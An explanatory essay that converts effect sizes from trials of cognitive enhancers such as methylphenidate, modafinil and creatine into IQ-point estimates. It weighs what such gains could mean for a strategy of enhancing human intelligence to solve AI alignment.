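# Converting the measured effects of cognitive enhancement into gains for AI alignment research

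## What is being converted, and why

Cognitive enhancement means improving healthy people's mental performance with drugs, electrical brain stimulation, training, better sleep or, more speculatively, changes to the genes of future children. Researchers test existing methods in trials and usually report the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. The better drugs tend to improve scores by about 0.2 standard deviations. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 24 studies of methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin, in rested adults and found an overall improvement of 0.21 standard deviations. It found an improvement of 0.12 for modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness.

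A quite different group is interested in enhancement because of AI. They think alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, is too hard for the people now doing it. They propose making people much more intelligent first, then having researchers more intelligent than Albert Einstein solve alignment.

A pill that raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations falls far short of producing a researcher beyond Einstein. On the most generous reading, which counts the whole gain on the test as a gain in intelligence, the pill adds 3 IQ points. Going from an IQ of 130, which about 1 person in 44 exceeds, to 160, which about 1 in 30,000 exceeds, takes 30 points, so even someone who starts out very able would need ten times the pill's effect. The generous reading probably overstates the gain, and by how much depends on assumptions that trial reports seldom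 discuss, since the people who run Ritalin trials are not trying to improve alignment research.

The best-known advocates of this enhance-then-align strategy are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that alignment is probably solvable, but that human researchers are not yet clever enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that it works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists who believed they were learning to make gold. In most sciences, researchers can learn from such mistakes and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mistake with superintelligent AI to kill everyone, so the theory has to be right "on the first critical try", as the companion page *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* puts it. Their evidence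 that people can occasionally do this is Einstein, who worked out general relativity by hard thinking from very little data, decades before satellite clocks made the effect plain. They think people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalizing, and might stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Such people would also keep ordinary human motives, which, they say, nobody knows how to build into an AI. Their plan requires a halt to AI development and then years or decades of work, and they call it very uncertain.

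### The measures

Take a memory test on which people recall 10 words on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If the scores follow the bell curve, about 68% of people recall between 7 and 13 words. Now give one group a pill and another a placebo, and suppose that the pill group averages 10.6 words and the placebo group 10. The standardized effect size, written *d* or SMD (for "standardized mean difference"), is the gap between the groups divided by the standard deviation:

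*d* = (mean with treatment − mean without treatment) / standard deviation = (10.6 − 10) / 3 = 0.2

Dividing by the standard deviation removes units such as words and milliseconds. As HTA Glossary's *standardised mean difference (SMD)* explains, this lets reviewers combine studies that measured the same thing on different scales. But it also makes a 0.2 on a button-pressing test look the same as a 0.2 on a test of reasoning.

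An effect of 0.2 would lift someone from the 50th percentile to the 58th, according to the bell-curve table in NIST's *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution*. The statistician Jacob Cohen labelled effects of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and a textbook figure, Macmillan's *Examples of Small, Medium, and Large Effect Sizes*, converts these into 3, 7.5 and 12 IQ points. That conversion is correct because the figure's hypothetical groups differ in IQ scores. Applying the same arithmetic to a memory or attention test needs a separate justification.

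IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, by construction. Test makers give the test to a large sample, rank the raw scores and stretch them to fit a bell curve. An IQ is therefore closer to a rank than to a quantity like height. It indicates how rare a performance is, and nothing guarantees that the step from 145 to 160 involves the same amount of extra ability as the step from 100 to 115. The rarities themselves follow from the bell curve:

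| IQ | Standard deviations above average | Share of people above | One person in | One person in, if everyone gained 0.2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 2.275% | 44 | 28 |
| 145 | 3 | 0.135% | 741 | 390 |
| 160 | 4 | 0.003% | about 30,000 | about 14,000 |

Thompson's *Visualising brightness* gives a more exact figure of 1 in 31,560 for the last row. The right-hand column shows why small gains can matter to a whole population. If everyone's IQ rose by 3 points, any single researcher would gain only those 3 points, but the number of people above 160 would more than double. This assumes that the gain reaches people already near the top and that the bell curve holds that far out.

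IQ tests also become unreliable at the top of the scale. A sample of 2,000 people, a respectable size for setting a test's norms, should contain about 45 people above 130 and most likely nobody above 160. RIOT IQ's *What does an IQ of 150 mean?*, from a company that makes IQ tests, puts scores of 160 and above outside the range that modern tests can measure. There is also no reliable IQ score for Einstein or von Neumann. "Beyond Einstein" describes a level of achievement, and any IQ number attached to it is a guess. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one or two steps beyond Einstein as a modest improvement, but it would be modest only for someone already at Einstein's level.

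The strategy is meant to increase general intelligence, or *g*. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even subjects with little in common. Later researchers have found the same pattern across nearly every kind of mental test. General intelligence is the name for the shared factor that statisticians extract from these correlations. It typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people on a given test. Total scores on a broad IQ battery correlate very closely with *g*, at above 0.95 for the widely used Wechsler tests.

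Single tests track general intelligence less well. A test's *g* loading is its correlation with general intelligence. In one Scottish sample that took a Wechsler battery, the loadings were 0.83 for vocabulary, 0.56 for repeating strings of digits, and 0.48 for a speeded task of matching symbols to digits. Drug trials tend to use tests of memory and attention, which are more like the digit tasks than the vocabulary test. A treatment could raise scores on such a test by improving the part of performance that is unrelated to general intelligence, and results from that test alone could not distinguish this from a gain in general intelligence.

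Researchers have long disputed whether *g* corresponds to any one thing in the brain. Spearman thought of it as something like mental energy. His critic Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations would appear if the mind consisted of many independent processes and each test drew on an overlapping sample of them. The disagreement matters more for enhancement than for testing. A test can predict school grades on either account, but if Thomson was right, raising general intelligence means improving many small things at once.

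Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, sorts possible gains by size in an *FAQ* on why weak methods deserve less effort than strong ones. Weak amplification adds less than 1 standard deviation of intelligence (under 15 IQ points), medium adds 1 to 2.5, and strong adds more than 2.5 (over 37 points). He calls the cutoffs arbitrary. A pill with an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would be well within the weak range even if the entire effect were on general intelligence.

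### The chain of conversion

Estimating from a trial how much cognitive enhancement would help AI alignment involves four quantities: the effects on a task, general intelligence, research output, and alignment. Each has to be converted into the next, and the later conversions have less evidence behind them.

*From a task to general intelligence.* The conversion fails if the treatment improves something particular to the task. The drug results show signs of this. The overall effect of 0.21 that Roberts and colleagues found for methylphenidate came mainly from recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42) and the ability to hold back a wrong response (0.27). That looks more like better concentration than higher intelligence, although subgroup results in small trials are noisy. Setionago (2025), on the psychology news site PsyPost, described a trial in which a low dose of the same drug made healthy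 adults more accurate on certain memory tasks but did not improve their overall cognition.

Benson-Tilsen expects this pattern from most easy interventions. The *FAQ* argues that they tend to improve alertness, focus or mood, which is useful, but probably don't raise the limit on how complicated an idea a person can understand or invent. Using a full IQ test instead of a narrow task helps only partly, because practice can raise IQ scores too without making people more intelligent. Duration is another problem, because Roberts and colleagues reviewed tests taken while the drug was active, whereas the IQ differences between people last for most of a lifetime.

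*From general intelligence to research output.* Research output means what a researcher produces, as measured by proxies such as papers, citations or patents. The conversion fails if a person who gains 10 IQ points does not go on to work like someone who has always had them. Studies of intelligence and achievement compare different people, who also differ in their schooling, the people around them and how long they have been thinking at their level of ability. An adult whose intelligence has just increased would not have the history of someone who had always been that intelligent.

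The payoff may also depend on the starting point. The *FAQ* claims, with a "citation needed" note, that raising a person's IQ from 130 to 160 adds much more to what they can do for the world than raising it from 100 to 130. If so, small gains among top researchers are worth more than a population average would suggest.

*From research output to alignment.* More research does not bring alignment closer if the additional results are wrong and nobody can tell. In most fields, papers and citations are a tolerable measure of progress because experiments and rival researchers eventually weed out the bad work. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that alignment works this way. On their account, the field could double its output and produce twice as many convincing mistakes. They think researchers have to get better at judging their own ideas, which paper counts don't measure. There is also no accepted unit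 for progress on alignment, so this last conversion does not produce a number.

Cognitive enhancement may not benefit alignment on balance, because some of the additional clever people would build more powerful AI. Benson-Tilsen, blogging as tsvibt (2025), accepts this objection as valid in *HIA and X-risk part 1* but gives a reason to expect a net benefit anyway. People who only want to make AI more powerful can learn by trial and error, because a failed attempt sets them back little and shows them what to fix. People who want a safe superintelligence get only one attempt, so they depend more on understanding worked out in advance. A general increase in the capacity for difficult ideas should therefore help safety more than capability. Benson-Tilsen adds that more intelligent leaders of AI companies might see the danger sooner, but concedes that very clever people can also talk themselves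 into false beliefs.

The argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It assumes that alignment allows only one attempt, which many researchers who study alignment by experimenting on existing models would dispute. The time available also matters. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, does not claim that any of the difficulties would defeat ordinary human scientists if they had a hundred years.

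Enhanced people might also reduce the danger without solving alignment. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that they could design better treaties and institutions, or speed up medicine and other sciences so much that the case for rushing towards superhuman AI weakened. tsvibt likewise argues that with millions of geniuses already working on cancer and ageing, there would be less reason to risk building it. These routes don't require anyone to recognize a correct theory of alignment. They depend instead on how many people receive the enhancement and what they choose to work on, and trials of cognitive enhancers don't measure either.

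## From an effect size to IQ points

The simplest conversion treats whatever test a trial used as if it were an IQ test:

IQ points = 15 × *d*

The rule gives the right answer if *d* is the gain divided by the spread of people's scores, if the people in the trial vary as much as the general population, and if the test measures the same thing as an IQ test. Trials of cognitive enhancers rarely meet all three conditions. Using the wrong spread can double or triple the answer, and a wrong assumption about what the test measures can change it more than tenfold.

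### The creatine trials

A creatine trial is a convenient test of the rule because the researchers did the conversion themselves. Creatine helps cells, including brain cells, recycle ATP, the molecule that supplies them with energy. A supplement might therefore plausibly help people think. *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive performance* (Sandkühler, Kersting and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 123 adults, in what was then the largest trial of creatine and cognition. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested and funded the study, according to *paper out now on creatine and cognitive performance*, the post announcing the results.

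In this crossover trial, each person took 5 grams of creatine a day for six weeks and a placebo for another six, in random order. Neither the participants nor the testers knew which was which. Getting that much creatine from food would take more than a kilogram of meat a day. About half the participants were vegetarians, who get almost none from their diet.

The researchers named two main tests in advance. Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices tests abstract reasoning. People see a three-by-three grid of geometric figures with one missing and choose the missing one from eight options. The trial used a ten-minute version with 20 puzzles. Backward digit span tests working memory. The tester reads out longer and longer strings of digits, and the person repeats each string in reverse.

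| Test | Extra correct answers on creatine | *d* | 15 × *d* | Published IQ figure | 95% interval in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 0.23 | 0.09 | 1.4 | 1 | about −1.4 to 4.1 |
| Backward digit span | 0.41 | 0.17 | 2.6 | 2.5 | about −0.1 to 5.2 |

The last column converts the published intervals with the simple rule, except that it uses a lower limit of about −0.02 answers for digit span, which is what the standard error of 0.22 implies. The paper prints this limit as −0.24, the same number as for Raven's, which looks like a misprint.

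Both intervals include zero, and neither result was statistically significant (*p* = 0.33 for Raven's and 0.064 for digit span). The digit-span *p*-value ranged from 0.009 to 0.37 depending on how the researchers handled extreme scores. They also calculated how many times more probable the data were if creatine had a small benefit than if it had none. The ratio was between two and six for digit span. For Raven's it was at most 1.6, which is hardly any evidence of a benefit.

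Eight further tests of attention, task switching, verbal fluency and several kinds of memory produced fourteen scores. Seven were better with creatine and seven with the placebo, but none of the differences was significant in the main analysis.

The trial deliberately repeated one from 2003, in which Rae and colleagues gave 45 young vegetarians the same dose for the same six weeks, tested them on the same two tasks, and found an effect of about 1 standard deviation on both. The simple rule converts that to 15 IQ points. Sandkühler and colleagues looked for a reason their own result was so much smaller but found none. The participants were of similar age, digit-span scores varied by almost the same amount in both trials, and the vegetarians in the new trial gained slightly less than the meat-eaters. The new digit-span and Raven's data were each more than five million times as probable under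 no effect as under an effect of the size Rae and colleagues reported.

In 2024 an expert panel of the European Food Safety Authority assessed a proposed health claim that creatine improves cognition. The applicant was Alzchem, which had made the powder for the 2023 trial. The panel concluded in *Creatine and improvement in cognitive function* (Turck, Bohn and colleagues, 2024) that a cause-and-effect relationship "has not been established". It set aside the 2003 trial and two others for faults that included missing details about randomization and poor adjustment for differences at the start. That left ten usable studies of healthy people. A few found a benefit on some measure, mostly after about a week at 20 grams a day, but the benefits did not recur at lower doses or over longer periods.

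In an October 2026 review, *Creatine and cognitive function*, Machado (2026) still considered creatine's cognitive benefits plausible but unproven. One problem is that little of the supplement reaches the brain. The few studies that measured brain creatine generally found a rise of 3 to 10%, though some detected none.

The best estimate for creatine is a gain of 1 to 2.5 IQ points by the simple rule, but the true gain could well be zero. Sandkühler and colleagues chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.45, or nearly 7 IQ points. The same design would need more than 900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.09 they observed on Raven's. Most trials of enhancers can't detect effects of one or two IQ points.

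### Which standard deviation?

Researchers who test the same people twice can calculate *d* with either of two standard deviations. One measures how much people's scores differ from each other. The other measures how much the change in score varies from person to person, and it is often far smaller.

*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a tutorial on planning experiments, illustrates the choice of standard deviation with made-up reaction times for ten people. On average, they recognize a word 17 milliseconds faster when a related word comes before it. Their average reaction times have a standard deviation of about 55 milliseconds, but the speedup varies much less from person to person, with a standard deviation of 17.7. Dividing 17 by 17.7 gives an effect of 0.96, and dividing it by 55 gives 0.31. The simple rule would turn these into 14 and 5 IQ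 points.

The IQ scale rests on how much people differ from each other, so only the 0.31 is suitable for conversion. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the formulas for getting from one to the other. He writes *d*<sub>z</sub> for the effect divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If scores are equally spread with and without the treatment, and *r* is the correlation between each person's two scores, then

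SD of the differences = SD of the scores × √(2(1 − *r*))

and therefore

*d* = *d*<sub>z</sub> × √(2(1 − *r*))

When people keep roughly the same rank from one session to the next, *r* is high, the differences between sessions vary little, and *d*<sub>z</sub> overstates the gain. At *r* = 0.7, *d* is 0.77 times *d*<sub>z</sub>, so a *d*<sub>z</sub> of 0.5 is a *d* of 0.39. The two are equal at *r* = 0.5, and below that *d*<sub>z</sub> is smaller.

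| Correlation between the two scores | *d* when *d*<sub>z</sub> = 0.5 | IQ points by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 5.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 3.4 |

*d*<sub>z</sub> is the right number for deciding how many people to test, because a consistent change is easier to detect. In Lakens's example of film ratings, *d*<sub>z</sub> is 1.50 and the ordinary *d* is 1.13. A researcher repeating the study would need 8 people if each rated both films, and 44 if each rated only one. But *d*<sub>z</sub> is an overestimate for the purpose of converting an effect to IQ points. Lakens cites critics who object to it because the correlation between each person's two scores makes an effect easier to detect without making it larger.

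Papers often write "*d*" for either version and leave out *r*. *Assessing the Evidential Value of Mental Fatigue and Exercise Research*, a synthesis of crossover experiments, used *d*<sub>z</sub> throughout, partly because the original studies seldom reported the correlation. A reader can still find out which version a paper used by comparing the reported value with the test statistic, *t*. In a simple crossover trial with *n* people, *d*<sub>z</sub> equals *t*/√*n*. With two separate groups totalling *N* people, the ordinary *d* is about 2*t*/√*N*.

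The creatine trial is a good candidate for this check. The Raven's result has a *t* of 0.98 with 118 people, which makes *d*<sub>z</sub> 0.09, the same as the published *d*. But the published standard errors imply a standard deviation between people of about 3 puzzles. Dividing the gain of 0.23 puzzles by 3 gives 0.08, or 1.1 IQ points. That probably explains why Sandkühler and colleagues put the gain at 1 point even though 15 × 0.09 is 1.4. The discrepancy is too small to matter here, but it could be several points in a trial with a large effect and a high correlation.

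A treatment may also change the spread of scores, for instance by helping weak performers but not strong ones. In that case, the right standard deviation is the one without the treatment.

The next problem is who takes part. Many trials recruit university students, who vary less in intelligence than the population does. If the outcome is a full IQ test, the rule becomes

IQ points = *d* × (standard deviation of IQ in the sample)

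In a sample with a standard deviation of 10 IQ points, an effect of 0.2 is worth 2 points, not the 3 it would be worth at the usual standard deviation of 15. Real samples are rarely that narrow. The Canadian undergraduates tested in *Music Training, Cognition, and Personality* had an average IQ of 106 and a standard deviation of 11. Uttl, Violo and Gibson (2024), in *Meta-analysis*, found that the average undergraduate now has an IQ of about 102, because many more people go to university than in the 1940s. They also reproduce figures from the sample used to set the norms for a Wechsler test, in which the standard deviation was 13.1 for people with some college education and 13.9 for graduates. With a standard deviation of 13 to 14, an effect of 0.2 is worth 2.6 to 2.8 points.

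A group with a high average IQ can still have a wide spread of scores. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory and general intelligence* used one sample with an average of 114 and a standard deviation of 15, the same standard deviation as in the general population. A standard deviation of ten points is therefore a low case, more likely to apply to a single selective university than to students at large.

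For a single task the correction is smaller still, because most of the variation in a narrow task comes from things other than general intelligence, and selecting clever people leaves that part alone. Suppose a task has a *g* loading of 0.5 and the sample differs from the population only in having an IQ spread of 10. Scores on the task would then vary 93% as much as in the population:

√(0.5² × (10/15)² + 1 − 0.5²) = 0.93

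An effect of 0.2 in that sample equals 0.19 in the population, so the simple rule gives 2.8 points instead of 3. Dividing the raw gain by the standard deviation from a published norming study is better still, because it avoids the problem. Sandkühler and colleagues did this for digit span, using Italian norms, and got 2.5 points, the same as with their own sample.

### One task is not an IQ test

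The choice of standard deviation usually matters less than the choice of test. Suppose a pill improves performance by 0.2 standard deviations on one task with a *g* loading of 0.5, which is close to the loadings of the digit-string and symbol-matching tests in the Scottish sample mentioned earlier. The gain could be worth 0.4 IQ points or 6, depending on what the pill does.

The low figure applies if the pill improves that task and nothing else. Suppose the task is one of ten subtests that add up to an IQ score, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the average correlation between subtests is 0.5. The variance of the total is then 10 from the subtests themselves plus 90 × 0.5 from the correlations between them, or 55, so its standard deviation is √55, about 7.4. Adding 0.2 to one subtest therefore raises the total by 0.2/7.4 = 0.027 standard deviations, or 0.4 IQ points. Even this overstates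 the gain in one respect, because the score rises only through that one subtest and the person's general intelligence has not changed.

The high figure applies if the pill raises general intelligence and the task improves only as a result. With a loading of 0.5, a person whose general intelligence is one standard deviation higher scores half a standard deviation higher on the task, on average. To raise the task score by 0.2 standard deviations, the pill would have to raise general intelligence by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 standard deviations, or 6 IQ points, twice the 3 points that the simple rule gives. A pill with an effect of 0.2 could therefore add more than 3 points, but only if more than half of the effect came from raising general intelligence.

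Multiplying by the loading instead of dividing by it gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 15 = 1.5 points. This discount for using an imperfect test is correct for comparing untreated people, but that doesn't justify applying it to a treatment effect. If one untreated person scores 0.2 standard deviations above another on the task, the best guess is that they differ by 0.1 standard deviations in general intelligence. The rest of the gap comes from skills specific to the task or from luck on the day.

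That guess averages over all the reasons why people's scores differ. A pill is only one of those reasons, and it may not have the average mixture of effects. Similarly, heavier people tend to be taller, but gaining 10 kilograms does not make someone taller. Multiplying gives the right answer for a pill only if the share of its effect that runs through general intelligence equals the square of the loading, in this case a quarter. A trial that tests only one task gives no reason to expect this.

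The same calculation for the three Scottish loadings, with *d* = 0.2 throughout, gives:

| Task | *g* loading | Only this task improves | *d* multiplied by the loading | Whole effect runs through *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.83 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Repeating digits | 0.56 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Matching symbols to digits | 0.48 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 6.3 |

In the right-hand column, the worse a task measures general intelligence (*g*), the larger the gain it implies. Someone could therefore get an impressive number by picking a poor test and assuming that the whole effect comes from a change in *g*.

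Nobody can observe general intelligence directly, but researchers can still check whether a treatment works through it, provided they give several tests. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, proved a simple condition. If a treatment affects a set of tests only through one common factor, then its effect on each test, divided by that test's loading, must be the same for all of them:

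(effect on test A) / (loading of A) = (effect on test B) / (loading of B)

A pill that raised general intelligence by 0.4 standard deviations and did nothing else would raise vocabulary by 0.33, digit repetition by 0.22 and symbol matching by 0.19, in proportion to each test's loading. A pill that only helped people match symbols would produce a gain of, say, 0.2 on that test and zero on the others. A pill that did both would produce gains in proportion to the loadings, plus an extra gain on symbol matching. Multiplying *d* by the loading doesn't correspond to any particular pattern, because thececulation isn't based on how the pill works.

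Tests can correlate well with each other and still fail this check. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied it to a well-known life-satisfaction questionnaire, comparing people's answers with whether they later died. The association with death differed between questions in a way that a single underlying "life satisfaction" could not produce. Antidepressant trials have a similar problem. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) estimated the drugs' effect on each symptom in a standard depression scale. The effects varied so widely that a comparable symptom missing from the scale might improve a great deal or get moderately worse. This variation is lost in the total score, and it can also be lost in an average over a battery of cognitive tests.

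VanderWeele and Vansteelandt note that failing the check rules out the single-factor explanation but does not establish what should replace it. Passing would not prove that explanation either. In Thomson's theory, general intelligence is an overlap between many separate processes, and a treatment could pass the check by improving most of them about equally. Such a treatment would be just as useful to anyone who wants more capable researchers.

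A short trial would do better with reasoning tests that have high loadings and need little prior knowledge than with vocabulary tests. Vocabulary also has a high loading, but people build it up over years, so a pill won't expand it in an afternoon. If an effect of 0.2 on a task with a loading of 0.5 came entirely from general intelligence, a reasoning test with a loading of 0.8 should improve by 0.32. A trial with about 150 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, so finding none would be good evidence against the 6-point conversion.

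The creatine results do not look like a rise in general intelligence. Raven's is usually considered one of the better single measures of *g*, but scores on it improved about half as much as scores on backward digit span. Scores on forward digit span, in which people repeat the digits in their original order, were slightly worse on creatine. However, the standard error was about 0.09 on each of the main tests, so the difference between Raven's and backward digit span could easily be chance.

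### Why published effects run high

All of this assumes that the published *d* is accurate. On average it is probably too large, mostly because of how results reach print. Small trials produce erratic estimates, some too high and some too low. Researchers and journals are keener to publish statistically significant findings, and in a small trial only a large estimate can be significant. The smallest effects that pass the usual threshold (*p* < 0.05) when a trial compares two separate groups are:

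| People in each group | Smallest significant *d* | IQ points by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.64 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 2.1 |

Suppose a treatment's true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, and many teams each test it on two groups of 20 people. Fewer than one team in ten will find a statistically significant benefit, and each of those will report an effect at least three times the true one. If the other teams don't publish, a reader will see several trials that all show a gain of about 10 IQ points or more. Machado makes the same complaint about creatine research, where many trials enrol only a few dozen people.

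Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the 2003 creatine trial partly because it had found the largest effect of any. An unusually large result is more likely than most to be partly luck, so a repeat will usually find a smaller effect. That may be what happened here, as the repeat found roughly a tenth of the original effect on Raven's and a sixth on digit span.

Giving people many tests has a similar effect, because some tests will show a benefit by chance. Turck and colleagues describe a trial in which 15 people took creatine and then breathed air with too little oxygen. One of its 17 cognitive measures showed a significant benefit. If the measures were independent and creatine did nothing, the chance of at least one significant difference would be 58%. A researcher who converts only the successful measure into IQ points, and leaves out the other sixteen, could be reporting a chance result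 as a gain in IQ.

Pooling trials in a meta-analysis averages out some of the luck, but it cannot recover unpublished results and can introduce errors of its own. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive function in adults*, pooled 16 trials and reported that creatine improved memory by 0.31 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.44. By the simple rule, that is almost 5 IQ points. But Citherlet (2026) objected, in a commentary of the same title, that several of the trials had given each person many memory tests and the analysis counted every test as if it came from different people. Two trials, with 53 women in total, supplied at least seven results each.

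Seven tests taken by the same people provide much less information than seven tests taken by separate groups. If the tests correlate at 0.5, treating them as independent makes the standard error half what it should be. The interval is then too narrow, and the trials that used the most tests get too much weight. For this reason, Turck and colleagues had already refused to draw any conclusion from the pooled figure.

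The same mistake affected an earlier meta-analysis by Prokopidis and colleagues, *Effects of creatine supplementation on memory in healthy individuals*, which put the effect on memory at 0.29. Citherlet reports that when they redid the calculation correctly, the overall effect was no longer significant, and only the benefit for older people remained. Even the original analysis found an effect of only 0.03, or half an IQ point, in participants aged 11 to 31. The overall figure depended on people aged 66 to 76, whose estimated effect was 0.88, so the average over both groups is not the relevant number for a plan that relies on working researchers.

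The standard correction for small samples multiplies *d* by 1 − 3/(4*N* − 9), where *N* is the total number of people in the two groups. It corrects a slight upward bias in the formula for *d* but doesn't account for unpublished results. For Lakens's film ratings, treated as coming from two groups of ten, it lowers *d* from 1.13 to 1.08. No comparable formula exists for publication bias, because the size of the correction depends on the missing results. Xu and colleagues found no significant signs of publication bias, but with so few trials, most of them small, their check could easily have missed it.

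### A recipe for the conversions

These steps turn a trial result into IQ points:

1. Start with an estimate that counts each person once, preferably from a large trial whose researchers named their main outcome in advance. Carry its interval through the later steps. If only small trials exist, treat their average as probably too high.
2. Make sure that *d* uses the spread of people's scores. If it uses the spread of the differences, multiply by √(2(1 − *r*)). If nobody reported *r*, try 0.5 and 0.8, which leave the effect unchanged and cut it by 37%.
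3. Multiply by 15. If the outcome is a full IQ test and the sample is narrow, multiply by the sample's own standard deviation instead.
4. If the outcome is a single task, call the result of step 3 the nominal gain and give a range around it. Dividing the nominal gain by 7.4 gives the rise in IQ score if only that task improved, with no rise in general intelligence. Dividing it by the *g* loading gives the rise if the whole effect runs through general intelligence. Results on other tests indicate which end is closer.

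For backward digit span in the creatine trial, the nominal gain is 2.5 points. If the test has the same loading as digit repetition in the Scottish sample, the possible gain ranges from 0.3 to about 4.5 points, before allowing for statistical uncertainty. The true gain is probably near the bottom of that range, because half of the fourteen other scores favoured creatine and half favoured placebo.

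## Stimulants and other drugs

The prescription drugs that healthy people most often use to think better are methylphenidate, modafinil and d-amphetamine. Roberts and colleagues ran a separate meta-analysis for each drug, using 47 studies of rested adults, most of them in their twenties. They divided each gain by the spread of people's scores, so the effects they report need no correction before conversion to IQ points. When a study included several doses, they used the highest, and when people were tested several times, they used the test closest to the drug's peak in the blood.

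| Kind of test | Modafinil (14 studies) | Methylphenidate (24 studies) | d-Amphetamine (10 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 0.12† | 0.21† | 0.21 |
| Recall | 0.09 | 0.43† | −0.10 |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 | 0.42† | 1.08 |
| Inhibition (holding back a wrong response) | 0.27 | 0.27† | 0.21 |
| Updating (replacing items in working memory) | 0.28† | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Switching between tasks | −0.02 | 0.02 | one study only |
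| Spatial working memory | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Selective attention | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

† Statistically significant.

The average effect of d-amphetamine is as large as methylphenidate's, but its 95% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.47. The two very large attention figures come from two and three studies respectively, and the results vary widely within each group. Roberts and colleagues conclude that d-amphetamine produces no improvement, but their data show only that an improvement has not been demonstrated.

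The methylphenidate results also come from few studies, four for recall and five for sustained attention. The effect on inhibition is no longer statistically significant if any one of four particular studies is removed. Another 22 papers qualified for the analysis but did not report the numbers it needed, and many of them had found no effect. If all 22 had found an average effect of zero and counted equally, the overall effects would shrink by about a third, to 0.14 for methylphenidate and 0.08 for modafinil. That is an extreme assumption, but Roberts and colleagues agree that the true effects may be smaller than their averages.

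Ilieva, Hook and Farah (2015), in *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, tried to estimate how much missing results matter. They analysed 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine together, three of them unpublished. If no results are missing, those of small studies should scatter evenly around those of large ones. If low results are missing, a method called trim and fill removes the most extreme high results, finds the new centre, and adds an imaginary low result to balance each of those high results.

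This correction left the effect on inhibition at 0.20. It reduced the effect on working memory from 0.13 to 0.06, on memory tested within half an hour from 0.20 to 0.12, and on memory tested between an hour and a week later from 0.45 to 0.26. The last reduction may be too large. The six largest effects on delayed memory came from a single laboratory, which gave low doses to men and often waited longer before testing them. Its experiments may really have produced larger effects, although no other laboratory in the analysis found effects as large.

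*The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* found an average effect of 0.10, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.15. The effect did not differ significantly between kinds of test, or between doses of 100 and 200 milligrams.

Recent work on caffeine has mostly found gains in speed and attention. *Caffeine and taurine*, a meta-analysis of caffeine and an amino acid that many energy drinks also contain, found larger effects on reaction time than on other mental abilities. The combination improved reaction time by 0.75 standard deviations. *Comparable improvements in selective, but not sustained, attention* compared caffeine with a mixture sold as a cognitive enhancer. On a test of sustained attention, caffeine made people faster and more accurate than a placebo did, but the mixture improved neither speed nor accuracy. Many researchers already drink coffee, so their current performance already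 includes any effect of caffeine.

A smoker's scores may improve on nicotine simply because the dose ends withdrawal. Heishman and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling 41 placebo-controlled studies of non-smokers and of smokers who had recently had nicotine. *Impact of Nicotine on Cognition in Patients With Schizophrenia* reports that they found improvements in fine motor control, short-term memory and working memory. *Nicotine and its derivatives in disorders of cognition* describes a meta-analysis by Majdi and colleagues of nicotine patches in healthy non-smokers, which found better attention but no effect on memory. The results therefore conflict on memory, which matters more for research than fine motor control does.

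### The effects in IQ points

The method from the last section gives three estimates. The low one assumes that only one subtest improves, the middle one is 15 × *d*, and the high one assumes that the whole effect comes from a change in general intelligence. The high estimate here uses an assumed *g* loading of 0.5 for every test.

| Drug and test | *d* | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
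| Methylphenidate, recall | 0.43 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 12.9 |
| Methylphenidate, sustained attention | 0.42 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| Methylphenidate, all tests | 0.21 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Modafinil, updating | 0.28 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Modafinil, all tests | 0.12 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Both stimulants, delayed memory after trim and fill | 0.26 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |

For methylphenidate, the high reading does not fit the other test results. To raise sustained attention by 0.42 standard deviations entirely through general intelligence, the drug would have to raise general intelligence by 0.84. Task switching should then improve by 0.25, even if its loading on general intelligence were only 0.3. Roberts and colleagues found an improvement of 0.02, with an upper limit of 0.18. Updating, which usually tracks intelligence more closely than switching does, improved by only 0.06.

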